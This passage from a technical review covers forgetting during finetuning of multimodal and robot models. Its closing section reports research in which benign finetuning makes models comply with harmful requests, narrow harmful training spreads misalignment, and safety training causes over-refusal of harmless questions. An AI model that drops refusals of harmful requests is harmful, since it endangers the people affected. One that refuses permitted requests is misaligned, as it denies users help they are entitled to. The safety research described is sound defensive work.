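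Whether adding data is worthwhile also depends on how much the model would forget without it. Li and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on five subjects in a row, from remote sensing to finance, with and without replay (further training on a stored sample from the earlier subjects). With O-LoRA, an earlier method for sequences of tasks, replay raised the mean final score over the five subjects from 48.3% to 59.4%. With their own full finetuning recipe, the mean was 66.9% without replay and 67.2% with it, so a hospital that may not keep old patient data would lose little by using this recipe without replay. However, the test measured only the five subjects, and a low learning rate alone had failed on ImageWikiQA.

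### Replay in reinforcement learning and conflicting gradients

Reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised finetuning in experiments by Shenfeld and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, but it can still damage skills outside the task. In *Beyond Reasoning Gains*, Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with rewards for solving reasoning problems about images. The model's scores rose on seven of nine benchmarks and fell on two. The larger drop was on LISA, which tests whether a model can mark out an object in an image.

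They then replayed general data during training, which consisted of descriptions of objects for the model to locate and images of text for it to read. The table gives scores on four of the nine benchmarks. The replay variants drew equally from each data source unless marked otherwise in the table.

| Training | LISA | Text recognition (OCRBench v2) | MathVerse | MMMU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.1 | 39.5 | 26.3 | 25.6 |
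| Reasoning only | 57.6 | 38.6 | 40.7 | 33.9 |
| With replay | 65.2 | 38.1 | 36.1 | 31.9 |
| With replay, sources sampled by size | 66.8 | 37.6 | 34.8 | 31.4 |
| With replay and a KL penalty | 65.1 | 39.6 | 34.0 | 29.6 |
| With replay and reweighting (RECAP) | 67.2 | 39.7 | 40.8 | 34.2 |

Plain replay restored the model's score on LISA, but the model scored 4.6 points lower on MathVerse, a test of mathematical reasoning, than it did when trained on reasoning alone. Replay did not help with text recognition, although the replayed data covered that skill. Adding a KL penalty towards the original model lowered the reasoning scores further.

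One likely cause is conflict between gradients. Two gradients conflict when their dot product is negative, so that a step that lowers one loss raises the other. Suppose the task gradient is (3, 0) and the gradient of the other loss is (−2, 1), with a dot product of −6. A small step of size η on the joint loss changes the two losses by about

−η(9 − 6λ) for the task and −η(5λ − 6) for the other data.

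With λ = 1, the task loss falls by 3η, a third as much as it would if we trained on the task alone, and the other loss still rises by η. With λ = 2, the other loss falls and the task loss rises. Both losses fall only if λ is between 1.2 and 1.5. This range shifts as the gradients change during training, and a fixed mixing ratio does not adjust to these shifts.

A simpler cause is that replay leaves fewer reasoning problems in each batch. This is probably not the whole explanation, because RECAP drew on the data in the same proportions and still matched the reasoning-only model on MathVerse.

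RECAP adjusts the weight of each objective as training proceeds. It compares the average loss over the latest window of steps, μ, with the average over the window before, μ̃. From these it computes a convergence rate c = μ̃/μ and an instability i = σ/(μ + μ̃), where σ measures how much the loss fluctuates over both windows. With K objectives, objective k gets the weight

λₖ = K·exp((cₖ + iₖ)/T) / Σⱼ exp((cⱼ + iⱼ)/T).

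The temperature T controls how unequal the weights can become, and Phan and colleagues set it to 5. The model soon learns correct formatting, and the rewards for it then have a c near 1 and an i near 0. Rewards for correct reasoning keep fluctuating, so they get more weight.

The scores are better than one would expect from the formula. Phan and colleagues report that, late in training, c is about 1 for many objectives and i is about 0.3 for reasoning accuracy. If the only other objective is a formatting reward with an i of 0, the two weights are 1.03 and 0.97. A 6% difference seems too small to account for nearly five points on MathVerse, though larger differences in the weights early in training may have contributed. The reported scores also have no error bars.

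The formula can also give less weight to a skill that the model is losing than to one it has already mastered. If a loss doubles from one window to the next, c is 0.5 and i is about 0.24, so the objective's priority is 0.74, while an objective whose loss is steady has a priority of 1. Phan and colleagues describe the rule as favouring objectives that converge slowly, but c is largest for a loss that is falling fast.

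An earlier method, MoDoMoDo, instead searches for a good fixed mixture in advance. It trains several models on different mixtures and uses their results to predict which mixture will do best. This multiplies the compute needed for training, and the search has to start again for each new target task. Without a search, RECAP scored higher than MoDoMoDo on five of six benchmarks and equalled it on the sixth, in a smaller test with Qwen2.5-VL-3B.

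Mixing tasks also shortened the model's written reasoning. The model wrote an average of about 67 words of reasoning per problem when trained on reasoning alone and about 27 with RECAP, without a loss of accuracy. Phan and colleagues regard this as a gain in efficiency. They also found that when they rewarded written reasoning on every task, the model soon stopped producing it on segmentation, where it was of little use.

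### When multi-task training harms open-ended answers

Huang, Liang and colleagues (2025) report in *Be Confident* that finetuning multimodal language models on several tasks at once often makes their answers worse on datasets that call for free-form responses. They attribute this to language priors, meaning that the model relies too much on which words usually follow one another and too little on the image.

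The researchers add an extra loss instead of more data. During training, the model processes each image twice, once unaltered and once with random noise added. The loss pulls the model's confidence in each token on the noisy image towards its confidence on the clean one. They report that this reduces the damage to open-ended answers and keeps performance on the finetuning tasks satisfactory.

A model that ignored images and relied entirely on language priors would satisfy the extra loss perfectly, because its confidence would be the same with and without noise. The method therefore relies on the ordinary task loss to make the model use the image. The task loss will not do this reliably if a model can guess the answers to many finetuning questions from their wording.

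The mixture of tasks may also cause problems. If most of the tasks have one-word or one-letter answers, the training data favour short answers, as the counting data did in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. Training on LLaVA-665K improved results on ImageWikiQA, but Li and colleagues tested this only with multiple-choice questions, which cannot show whether free-form answers got worse. A developer whose users will ask for descriptions or explanations needs to include examples of both in the mixture and test them separately.

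## Robot policies built on vision-language models

Developers usually train a vision-language-action model (VLA) by behaviour cloning. People steer the robot through a task many times, and the model learns to reproduce the robot's movements. These demonstrations are an unusually narrow finetuning set because they cover few rooms and objects and repeat the same instructions. They also require the model to output robot actions, which it never did in pretraining.

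### How narrow the demonstrations are

The data used to finetune robot policies can be limited. Kachaev and colleagues found that finetuning on actions degrades a policy's visual features, using 1,400 simulated demonstrations with 16 objects and 16 tables. In *Generalizable VLA Finetuning via Representation Anchoring and Language-Action Alignment*, Dalal, Patel and colleagues (2026) taught a physical robot arm to insert a wire into a red cable holder from five arrangements, always with the same instruction. Large projects also have limited data from the robot they want to control. In *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) at the company Physical Intelligence developed a household policy whose training data included about 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes.

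If a scene always comes with the same instruction, a model can predict the right movement from the image alone, so training doesn't reward it for using the instruction. Dalal and colleagues trained a policy to pick up a green mug in a scene that also contained a pink one. When they rearranged the objects and asked for the pink mug, the robot picked up the green one in 18 of 20 physical trials.

They conclude that finetuning had erased the concept of colour from the pretrained vision-language model inside the policy. However, the test result would be the same if the policy still recognised pink but ignored the instruction. This second explanation is plausible because Kachaev and colleagues found that another policy could still pick out colours even though it had lost many other concepts.

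Robot commands are also a new kind of output for the model. A typical command has seven numbers: three for the change in the hand's position, three for its rotation and one for the gripper. The policy predicts several commands at a time, and if it outputs them as tokens, it must generate the tokens one by one. Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, cite a delay of about 750 milliseconds for one second of movement in π0-FAST, which outputs tokens this way.

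Many developers add an action module, a smaller network that takes the backbone's features as input and directly outputs the robot's actions as numbers. The module starts with random weights, and according to the feature distortion theory of Kumar and colleagues, training a pretrained encoder together with a randomly initialised head distorts the encoder's features.

### What finetuning on actions damages

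Kachaev and colleagues compared OpenVLA, a robot policy with 7 billion parameters, with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built from. In their simulated VL-Think test, a robot arm has to put a carrot on the one of several picture boards that matches an instruction, such as the board showing a yield sign or an odd number. The carrot starts where the arm can grasp it reliably, so that failures mostly reflect trouble interpreting the pictures or the instruction. Prismatic cannot move an arm, so the researchers showed it still images of the scenes and asked whether the named board was present and where.

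The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations of about two or three points. The last column is for a version of OpenVLA trained with an added penalty, described below.

| What the boards show | Prismatic | OpenVLA | OpenVLA with alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 69 | 69 | 82 |
| Shapes | 59 | 40 | 48 |
| Odd and even numbers | 45 | 43 | 42 |
| Laundry symbols | 37 | 30 | 29 |
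| Arrows | 47 | 26 | 24 |
| Traffic signs | 48 | 29 | 28 |
| Public information signs | 62 | 24 | 30 |
| Weather icons | 62 | 32 | 27 |

The policy lost the most on signs, arrows and weather icons, but nothing on colours. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that it still recognises colours because colour is useful for control and common in robot data, whereas few demonstrations involve weather icons. They asked Prismatic to choose between three positions (left, centre and right). If there were three boards, a random choice would succeed about 33% of the time, which would mean OpenVLA did no better than chance in five of the eight categories.

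A general problem with control is unlikely to explain the losses, because OpenVLA matched Prismatic on colours while making the same kind of movement. Part of the gap could still come from turning knowledge into movement, since answering a question and moving a carrot are different tasks.

Kachaev and colleagues also found that attention in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-VL, another multimodal language model, concentrated on the object named in the text, while in OpenVLA it spread to the background and to other objects. They also plotted embeddings of the words "cup", "bottle" and "knife" in questions about photographs. The three words formed separate clusters in Prismatic but overlapped in OpenVLA. These plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances, so the test scores are stronger evidence.

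A linear classifier on the policy's frozen image features gave a more precise measure. Its accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was 79.9% before OpenVLA was finetuned on the 1,400 demonstrations and 77.5% afterwards. This comparison leaves out the damage from OpenVLA's earlier training on a large amount of robot data. Still, the loss from finetuning was small, and the features continued to separate most kinds of object. Onda and colleagues found something similar in CLIP, whose image features still separated the classes after their match with text had weakened.

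### Aligning visual features with a separate teacher

Kachaev and colleagues' remedy adds a penalty on the policy's features for each patch of the image. Unlike in self-distillation, the teacher is not an earlier copy of the policy but a separate image encoder called C-RADIOv3. The loss is

L = L_action − (λ/k) Σⱼ cos( P(hⱼ), zⱼ ).

Here hⱼ is the policy's feature vector for patch j in a middle layer, zⱼ is the teacher's vector for the same patch, and k is the number of patches. The projector P converts the policy's 4,096 numbers per patch into the teacher's 768. The cosine is highest when two vectors point in the same direction, so the penalty constrains the direction of the features but not their size. The teacher's features can be computed before training, so the penalty adds little computation.

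The projector has to stay fixed because a trainable one can learn to map the policy's features to the teacher's, which lowers the penalty without improving the policy. Training the projector reduced average success on unfamiliar objects and instructions from 61% to 54%. Applying the penalty to the middle layers worked better than applying it to the early or late ones.

The policies were tested in simulation with 128 random seeds. The table groups the 13 tests by type of shift and gives the average success rate for each type in per cent.

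| Shift | Plain finetuning | Image encoder frozen | Alignment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar objects, containers and instructions | 53 | 3 | 61 |
| Changed textures and image noise | 66 | 2 | 72 |
| Changed starting positions and moved objects | 33 | 3 | 39 |

The penalty raised success in 12 of the 13 tests, but in the other, where objects moved during the task, success fell from 23% to 20%. Freezing the image encoder prevented the policy from learning the task at all. Kachaev and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the frozen features and the parts of the policy that kept changing.

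Some of the gain probably comes from new visual knowledge. With the penalty, the linear classifier reached 82.1%, up from 79.9% before finetuning, so the teacher improved the features as well as protecting them. The choice of teacher also mattered. With SigLIP, a weaker teacher in these tests, average success on the three kinds of shift was 54%, 65% and 35%, almost the same as with plain finetuning.

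The penalty did much less to restore lost concepts. Success in VL-Think rose on colours, shapes and public information signs but stayed the same or fell in the other categories. Kachaev and colleagues write that success on colours and shapes surpassed Prismatic's, but their figures show this only for colours. The penalty protects visual features on robot images, and those images contain few laundry symbols or traffic signs.

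### Co-training with web data

Black and colleagues co-trained π0.5 in two stages. The first used data from many robots and web data consisting of captions, object locations and questions about images. Mobile robots doing household tasks supplied only 2.4% of the examples in this stage. The second stage specialised the model for such robots and added an action module, but kept the web data in the mixture.

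They trained versions of the model without each source to see what it contributed, and tested them on physical robots. One evaluation used mock kitchens and bedrooms absent from the training data. The robots put dishes in a sink, put items in a drawer, collected laundry and made a bed, with 10 trials per task for each version. Removing the web data made no statistically significant difference to the average score, but with only 40 trials per version, the test could have missed a modest effect. Success at putting items in the drawer did fall.

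Another evaluation tested whether the robot followed instructions to move one of five objects. The named object was further away than the others. A policy that ignored the instruction would choose correctly at most about 20% of the time. Some of the objects belonged to categories absent from the robot data, such as a funnel, a pill bottle and safety goggles. Removing the web data made the model significantly worse with these objects. Black and colleagues do not state how many trials this test used.

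The two results are compatible. Dishes and laundry appear in the robot data, so a policy can learn to handle them from demonstrations. Finding a funnel requires knowledge of what the word means, which could only have come from the web data or the original vision-language model.

Web data also helped π0.5 plan. Given a broad command such as "clean the bedroom", the model first writes a smaller task, such as "pick up the pillow", and then acts on it. When trained without web data, it performed significantly worse on tasks it wrote itself.

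These experiments do not show how much of the benefit comes from preventing forgetting. The web data included extra pictures of household objects with their locations marked, which could have given the model knowledge that the backbone lacked. Testing the backbone on the same objects before robot training would help separate these two effects.

More varied robot data were at least as important. Removing recordings from other robots in homes, or from robots in laboratories, significantly reduced both household performance and instruction following. Black and colleagues varied the number of homes in the mobile-robot data from 3 to 104 without changing the number of training examples. Performance generally improved with more homes, and at 104 it was similar to that of a model trained on data from the test homes. This is direct evidence that more varied demonstrations can reduce the shift a policy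 faces, rather than only help the policy cope with it.

### Knowledge insulation

Even with co-training, a new action module can disturb the backbone. To prevent this, Driess and colleagues, also at Physical Intelligence, proposed knowledge insulation, which trains the backbone on actions through its own loss and blocks gradients from the action module.

The experiments use PaliGemma as the backbone. A method called FAST first compresses each chunk of demonstrated movements into tokens. The backbone learns to predict both these tokens and the text answers in the web data, using the usual next-token loss. This teaches it features useful for control while keeping the form of its pretraining task.

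The action module learns the same movements as continuous numbers by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated action a with random noise ω,

aᵗ = t·a + (1 − t)·ω, with t between 0 and 1,

and the module learns to predict ω − a from the mixture and the backbone's features. Suppose the action is 0.8, the noise is −0.4 and t is 0.25. The mixture is −0.1, and the correct prediction is −1.2. Moving 0.75 of the way against that prediction gives −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, the demonstrated action. When it controls the robot, the module starts from pure noise and removes it in a few steps.

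The module reads the backbone through attention, which compares queries with keys and then combines the matching values. Driess and colleagues place a stop-gradient, written sg, on the backbone's keys K_b and values V_b wherever the module uses them:

attention scores = [ Q_a sg(K_b)ᵀ , Q_a K_aᵀ ],

module features = P_ab sg(V_b) + P_aa V_a.

The subscript a marks the module's own quantities. A softmax turns the scores into attention weights, P_ab for the backbone's tokens and P_aa for the module's. The stop-gradient passes numbers forward unchanged but treats them as constants when training computes gradients. For the backbone weights θ, this means that

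gradient of (L_tokens + αL_flow) = gradient of L_tokens.

The model also prevents the action tokens and the continuous actions from attending to each other, because otherwise one could reveal the answer to the other during training. At inference, the backbone still processes the images and the instruction, but the action module produces the movement, which avoids the delay of generating action tokens one at a time.

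Random weights in the module could harm the backbone by passing misleading gradients to it. For example, suppose the module multiplies a backbone feature h = 2 by a weight w, and the correct output is 3. With a well-trained weight of 1.4, the output is 2.8, and the gradient of the squared error with respect to h is 2(2.8 − 3)(1.4) = −0.56. Gradient descent raises h slightly, which brings the output closer to 3. With a random weight of −0.5, the output is −1 and the gradient is 2(−1 − 3)(−0.5) = 4. Gradient descent then lowers h sharply, even though a well-trained module needs a higher h. The stop-gradient blocks this harmful gradient until the module has learned a sensible weight, but it also blocks the useful gradient afterwards.

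Driess and colleagues tested the method on physical robots, running each policy for 10 episodes per task. In one task, a robot arm in an unfamiliar scene had to open a drawer, put three objects inside and close it. Without the stop-gradient, the policy scored significantly lower and had trouble following instructions. Freezing the whole backbone did not work either, and the resulting policy scored 0% in the shirt-folding test. Features learned from web images alone were evidently not enough for these tasks.

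The stop-gradient made less difference when the training data included general image-and-text tasks from the web. On a table-clearing task, for example, a policy trained with web data but no stop-gradient also followed instructions well. Removing the web data hurt instruction following much more in that policy than in the one with the stop-gradient, so the two protections overlap. Web data remained particularly important for objects that the robot had never seen in training, as in the tests of π0.5.

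Insulation also sped up training. On the table-clearing task, π0, which trains its backbone through the action module, needed 7.5 times as many steps to reach similar performance. Predicting both kinds of action adds about 20% to the compute for each training step, so the method still uses less in total. On DROID, a public set of physical tests with unfamiliar scenes and objects, the insulated policy's advantage was less certain. It scored 0.55 and π0 scored 0.49, each with an uncertainty of 0.09.

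### Anchoring, MAPS and co-training compared

Dalal and colleagues tested regularisation and co-training on the same small policy, VLA-Adapter, whose backbone has about half a billion parameters. Their own method, Anchor-Align, adds two losses to behaviour cloning:

L = L_action + 0.05·L_anchor + 0.02·L_align.

The anchor loss is self-distillation from a frozen copy of the backbone. The backbone and its frozen copy process the same robot images and instructions, and the loss is the mean squared difference between their features in all 24 layers. It therefore covers both word and image features, whereas the penalty used by Kachaev and colleagues covers only image patches in one layer.

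The alignment loss trains the backbone to name the direction of the demonstrated movement. A program computes the labels from the demonstrations, so no one has to write them. It averages the movement over a chunk, finds the axis with the largest change and assigns one of six words: up, down, left, right, forward or backward. For example, if the average movement is (0.1, −0.4, 0.2), the program picks the second axis and uses the minus sign to choose between that axis's two words. It skips chunks in which the hand hardly moves.

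They compared this with three other ways of protecting the backbone:

- The frozen baseline trains only the action module.
- MAPS penalises the distance of the weights from their pretrained values, and holds the vision layers more tightly than the layers closer to the actions.
- The co-training baseline combines 25,000 questions and captions about images with knowledge insulation. A quarter of its training examples are web data.

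The table shows success rates, in per cent, on simulated tests. LIBERO-PRO changes the wording of instructions, the objects or their positions. LIBERO-Plus changes seven other conditions, including the camera angle, the lighting and the arm's starting position.

| Method | Reworded instructions | Swapped objects | Swapped positions | LIBERO-PRO mean | LIBERO-Plus mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 91.1 | 89.6 | 2.3 | 61.0 | 85.1 |
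| Frozen backbone | 56.0 | 73.4 | 0.0 | 43.1 | 59.9 |
| Co-training with insulation | 53.6 | 92.0 | 0.0 | 48.5 | 72.4 |
| MAPS | 93.0 | 90.2 | 11.6 | 64.9 | 86.3 |
| Anchor loss only | no figure | no figure | no figure | 68.1 | 87.3 |
| Alignment loss only | no figure | no figure | no figure | 65.9 | 88.6 |
| Anchor-Align | 97.0 | 96.2 | 22.6 | 71.9 | 90.3 |

Dalal and colleagues report that Anchor-Align's gains were statistically significant over five training seeds. Both forms of regularisation beat behaviour cloning. Penalising features (the anchor loss) worked somewhat better than penalising weights (MAPS), by 3.2 points on LIBERO-PRO but only 1.0 on LIBERO-Plus.

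Co-training did poorly here, unlike in the physical tests at Physical Intelligence. Dalal and colleagues used their own reimplementation, with a much smaller model, far less web data and only 10,000 training steps. They suggest that general web questions compete with learning the details of a particular task. Compared with behaviour cloning, the largest drops were on reworded instructions, from 91.1% to 53.6%, and on noisy images, from 89.5% to 48.4%. Co-training is supposed to protect language understanding in particular, so the drop on reworded instructions suggests that this version did not do what the original method does.

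The baseline also combines co-training with insulation, so the comparison cannot show which caused the loss. Another policy in the study, LAP, also blocks the action module's gradients, but trains its backbone to describe movements in words. It averaged 66.9% on LIBERO-PRO and succeeded in 12.4% of the tests with swapped positions. LAP is a larger model with different training, but its results show that blocking these gradients does not alone cause poor scores.

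Co-training scored 0% on swapped positions, which Dalal and colleagues treat as evidence that it fails to transfer the backbone's understanding. But plain behaviour cloning reached only 2.3%, so this failure is not specific to co-training. Even Anchor-Align failed in more than three-quarters of these tests. Preserving features is not enough to stop a policy from moving to a particular place once it has learned to do so.

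They also measured how much general visual understanding the backbone kept after training, using GQA, a set of questions about photographs. Behaviour cloning removed 94% of the backbone's accuracy within 10,000 steps, while Anchor-Align kept about 65% of it. The frozen backbone kept all of its accuracy but produced the worst policy in the table, so preserved knowledge helps only if the action module can use it.

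To test whether the meaning of the direction words mattered, Dalal and colleagues shuffled them, so that "right" might stand for a forward movement. The model still had to tell six directions apart, and the anchor loss stayed in place, but the LIBERO-PRO mean fell to 61.4%. Unrelated words such as "purple" gave 63.3%. Both are lower than the 68.1% for the anchor loss alone, so adding wrong words was worse than adding none. Teaching the backbone false meanings probably worked against the anchor loss, which is meant to preserve the true ones.

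Anchor-Align increased the time per training step by 28%, because each batch also has to pass through the frozen copy. The co-training baseline increased step time by 95% and used about seven times as much additional memory as Anchor-Align.

### Physical tests of anchoring

Dalal and colleagues also compared Anchor-Align with behaviour cloning on physical robots, using both VLA-Adapter and StarVLA, which has a different backbone and a flow-matching action module. They did not test MAPS, co-training or the two losses separately on the robots, so only the simulated results compare regularisation with co-training. The table gives success rates in per cent over 20 trials, first for behaviour cloning and then for Anchor-Align.

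| Task | VLA-Adapter | StarVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Insert a wire into a green holder after training on a red one | not tested | 10 → 50 |
| Put broccoli on a plate, new arrangement | 20 → 40 | 35 → 50 |
| Put the green mug on a plate, new arrangement | 20 → 35 | 30 → 60 |
| Pick the named object out of clutter | 40 → 85 | 45 → 70 |
| Grasp a bottle from a moving person | 50 → 70 | not tested |
| Carry a plate of tomatoes with two arms | 5 → 100 | not tested |
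| Carry the plate in changed surroundings | 0 → 70 | not tested |

Anchor-Align did better in every comparison, but 20 trials are too few to measure the size of each gain precisely. An improvement from 20% to 35% means seven successes instead of four, which could easily be due to chance. The increase from 8 to 17 successes in clutter is much harder to explain by chance. When asked for the pink mug, the StarVLA policy with Anchor-Align picked it up in all 20 trials but placed it on the plate in only eight.

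Preventing forgetting is unlikely to explain the whole gain on the plate-carrying task. Behaviour cloning failed in 95% of trials even in the training surroundings, where a policy should need little general visual knowledge. For this task, the alignment loss gave each arm its own direction word, and the two arms stayed at more similar heights. The extra training signal about movement may therefore have contributed more to the gain than the anchor did.

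Dalal and colleagues also sorted the single-arm robot's failures by cause. With Anchor-Align, failures where the arm approached the wrong object fell from 10 to 1, and failures where it confused similar-looking objects fell from 7 to 0. Failures where the arm ignored the scene and repeated a movement from training fell less, from 15 to 9.

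## Preserving safety behaviour

Finetuning a model on harmless data can make it refuse fewer harmful requests, because training without examples that require a refusal does nothing to preserve refusals. Finetuning on harmful data about one narrow subject can make the model behave badly on subjects the data doesn't cover, which researchers call emergent misalignment.

### How harmless data can weaken refusals

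Suppose a model's log-odds of refusing a request are 6h + b, where h is 1 for a harmful request and 0 for a harmless one, and b is the model's general tendency to refuse. Training on harmless requests with helpful answers can lower b but cannot change the coefficient 6, because h is always 0 in the training data.

| General tendency to refuse, b | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
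|---|---|---|
| −4, the original model | 88% | 2% |
| −7, after training on helpful answers | 27% | 0.1% |
| −1, after training on many refusals | 99% | 27% |

The model in the second row distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones as well as before, but it now fulfils most requests of both kinds. Raising b again restores the refusals, though raising it too far makes the model refuse harmless requests. A real network has no single number for its tendency to refuse, and training pushes b down only weakly when the model already answers 98% of harmless requests, so the example shows how refusals can be lost but not how quickly.

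*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for text models. It argues that harmless finetuning disrupts a mechanism near the output that directs the model towards a refusal, which would explain why refusals are easy to lose and easy to recover.

### Evidence from text, image and audio models

Finetuning on ordinary data has been known to weaken safety in text models since *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), which finetuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on two ordinary instruction datasets, Alpaca and Dolly. That paper also noted that developers build many vision-language models similarly, by finetuning a finished text model on new data. In *RefusalGuard* (2026), even LoRA training on school mathematics problems substantially weakened safety, though less than training on harmful data did.

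Medical finetuning can reduce a model's safety greatly or only slightly. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026), the rate of unsafe responses to high-risk medical questions was 1.6% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but 61.2% for one medical version of it and 4.8% for another. Larger models are not necessarily less affected. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, medical finetuning lowered the safety score of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 5.60 to 4.50 and that of a 32-billion-parameter one from 6.40 to 4.85.

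*The Forgotten Shield* (2026) reports similar evidence for a model that takes images. It found that Lingshu-7B, a medical version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored lower than the original on both general and medical safety but did better on medical tasks. Comparing two released models cannot show which part of the finetuning caused the decline in safety.

The most detailed multimodal experiments use audio. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) finetuned three audio language models on harmless spoken questions and answers. It then gave each model harmful requests in synthesised speech and used an automatic classifier to count the harmful responses.

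They also varied which harmless examples they trained on. They measured each example's distance from the nearest harmful request, either in meaning or in sound. The table gives the percentage of AdvBench's harmful requests that got a harmful response after training on a quarter of the harmless examples.

| Model | Before finetuning | Random quarter | Closest in meaning | Closest in sound | Furthest in meaning |
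|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 4.6 | 5.4 | 87.1 | 34.6 | 3.3 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 7.7 | 13.9 | 20.2 | 2.9 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.2 | 5.2 | 9.4 | 23.5 | 5.2 |

The 87.1% is the highest figure among dozens of combinations, so the random samples are a better guide to what a developer should expect. Roh and colleagues trained three models on random samples of three sizes from one dataset, then ran two safety tests on each. Harmful responses increased in 15 of the 18 results, but unevenly. Kimi-Audio gave harmful responses to 2.9% of requests after training on a random half of the data and to 32.7% after training on a random three-quarters.

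Training on the examples furthest from harmful requests protected two of the models, but not Qwen2.5-Omni. Safety also depended on whether the training data were recordings or transcripts. When Roh and colleagues trained Audio Flamingo 3 on transcripts, instead of recordings, of the quarter of examples closest in meaning to harmful requests, its rate of harmful responses fell to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher with transcripts (16.4%) than with recordings (9.4%).

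All three models kept their audio encoders frozen during finetuning, so the loss of safety behaviour must have arisen later in the network. To locate it, Roh and colleagues computed a refusal direction in each layer of the language models of two of them. This direction is the average internal state on requests the original model refused, minus the average on requests it fulfilled. After audio finetuning, the internal states had shifted along this direction, away from refusal, in the late layers (20 to 26 of 28). The measurement is weak for Qwen2.5-Omni because the original model fulfilled only one of the 520 requests, so the average for fulfilled requests comes from a single example.

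Roh and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer refuse them. Adding an instruction to refuse harmful requests brought harmful responses close to zero on AdvBench, even in the most damaged versions. Unless the instruction made the models refuse indiscriminately, they must still have recognised which requests were harmful. Frozen encoders alone would not establish this, because recognising a request as harmful depends partly on the language model.

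### Adding refusals to the training data

Developers can add refusals to finetuning data that lack them. Wang, Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Really Need Curated Malicious Data for Safety Alignment*, tested this on LLaVA models, whose image training data contain hardly any refusals. They mixed 5,000 ordinary examples from LLaVA's training data with VLGuard, a set of 2,000 examples that includes harmful requests paired with refusals.

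The table gives percentages for LLaVA-1.5-7B. The image attacks put part of a harmful request into a picture. The other two columns come from XSTest, a set of text questions that checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

| Data added in finetuning | Successful image attacks | Harmful text requests refused | Harmless text requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.37 | 75.5 | 92.0 |
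| VLGuard and ordinary data | 0.18 | 96.5 | 77.2 |
| The same, with unrelated images | 0.18 | 93.0 | 79.2 |
| The same, with one-sentence refusals | 0.12 | 99.0 | 70.8 |
| VLGuard alone | 0.05 | 99.0 | 52.0 |

The share of refusals in the data mattered more here than the harmful images or the explanations in the refusals, which made little difference. Without the ordinary examples, about two-thirds of the conversations contained refusals, and the four models in the study answered only 43% to 62% of harmless questions.

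Wang and colleagues then tried training data with no harmful requests. They took 2,000 harmless medical conversations about images, replaced one answer in each with a refusal, and again added 5,000 ordinary examples. This also made the LLaVA models much safer. They conclude that image training had hidden the models' safety behaviour rather than erased it. In the example above, refusals of harmless questions can only raise b, which would restore refusals in the same way.

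The scoring method overstates the benefit of this remedy. Wang and colleagues counted an attack as failed if the answer contained a typical refusal phrase, so a model that refused everything would score perfectly. XSTest checks whether models refuse harmless text prompts, but it doesn't cover questions about images, where such refusals can be much more frequent. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites an earlier result for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which refused 21% of the harmless requests in an image-based test before finetuning on VLGuard and 95% afterwards.

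Training a model to refuse harmful requests in one kind of task can make it refuse more of them in another. In its own experiments, *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* finetuned models to refuse harmful requests to locate something in an image. The models also refused harmful questions about images more often, even when the added refusals included no such questions, and over-refusal rose less than with VLGuard. But a high refusal rate may depend on the wrong features. *Safety Mirage* (2025) found that models finetuned on safety data had partly learned to react to superficial wording, which made their refusals brittle.

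### Emergent misalignment in a vision-language model

In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) studied how far bad behaviour spreads when a model is finetuned on harmful data. They used Gemma3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter Google model that accepts images and text. They cite earlier work in which text models finetuned only to write insecure code also gave malicious advice about everyday life.

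They built a set of about 1,800 image-text pairs, each a photograph of a face with a question that invited racial stereotypes and an answer that supplied them. They trained the model once on 1,500 of these, using LoRA in both the vision and language parts. The two tests, neither related to faces or race, were 150 text prompts on general knowledge, reasoning and following instructions, and 250 ordinary questions about photographs.

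The finetuned model answered every question three times, and another model, GLM-4.6V, scored each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100. Gulati and Raval kept the worst of the three scores for each question, and the table gives the averages of these.

| Model | Questions with images | Text only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.4 | no figure |
| LoRA rank 8 | 39.1 | 1.2 |
| LoRA rank 128 | 70.7 | 41.2 |
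| LoRA rank 256 | 71.4 | no figure |
| Rank 128, then finetuned on harmless data | 40.8 | no figure |
| Rank 128, with the best steering | 50.4 | no figure |

Keeping only the worst of three answers measures what the model can produce rather than what a user would usually see. Averaging the scores of the three answers instead lowered the rank-128 score on images from 70.7 to 55.2, which is still far above the original model's score. The effects of rank and of images remained.

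Misalignment increased with LoRA rank but had nearly levelled off by rank 128. A higher rank also lets the model learn more from the same data, and Gulati and Raval do not compare how well the models learned the face questions at each rank. A lower rank may therefore have reduced misalignment only because the model learned less.

They also mixed harmful and harmless examples in different proportions at rank 128, and report a score of 39.12 ± 1.51 with only 10% harmful data. They report the same score and uncertainty for rank 8 with harmful data alone. Two separate experiments are unlikely to match to two decimal places on both numbers, so one figure may be a copying error. The size of the rank effect and the claim that 10% harmful data is enough both remain uncertain until someone checks the original results.

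Their repairs were only partly successful. Another round of finetuning, on about 2,000 harmless examples from a different subject, reduced the score from 70.7 to 40.8. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, LLaVA-OneVision similarly recovered after training on medical questions, but much more fully.

Steering leaves the weights alone and changes the model's internal state while it writes. Gulati and Raval computed the average difference c between the internal states of the finetuned and original models, then subtracted a multiple of it:

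corrected state = h − αc.

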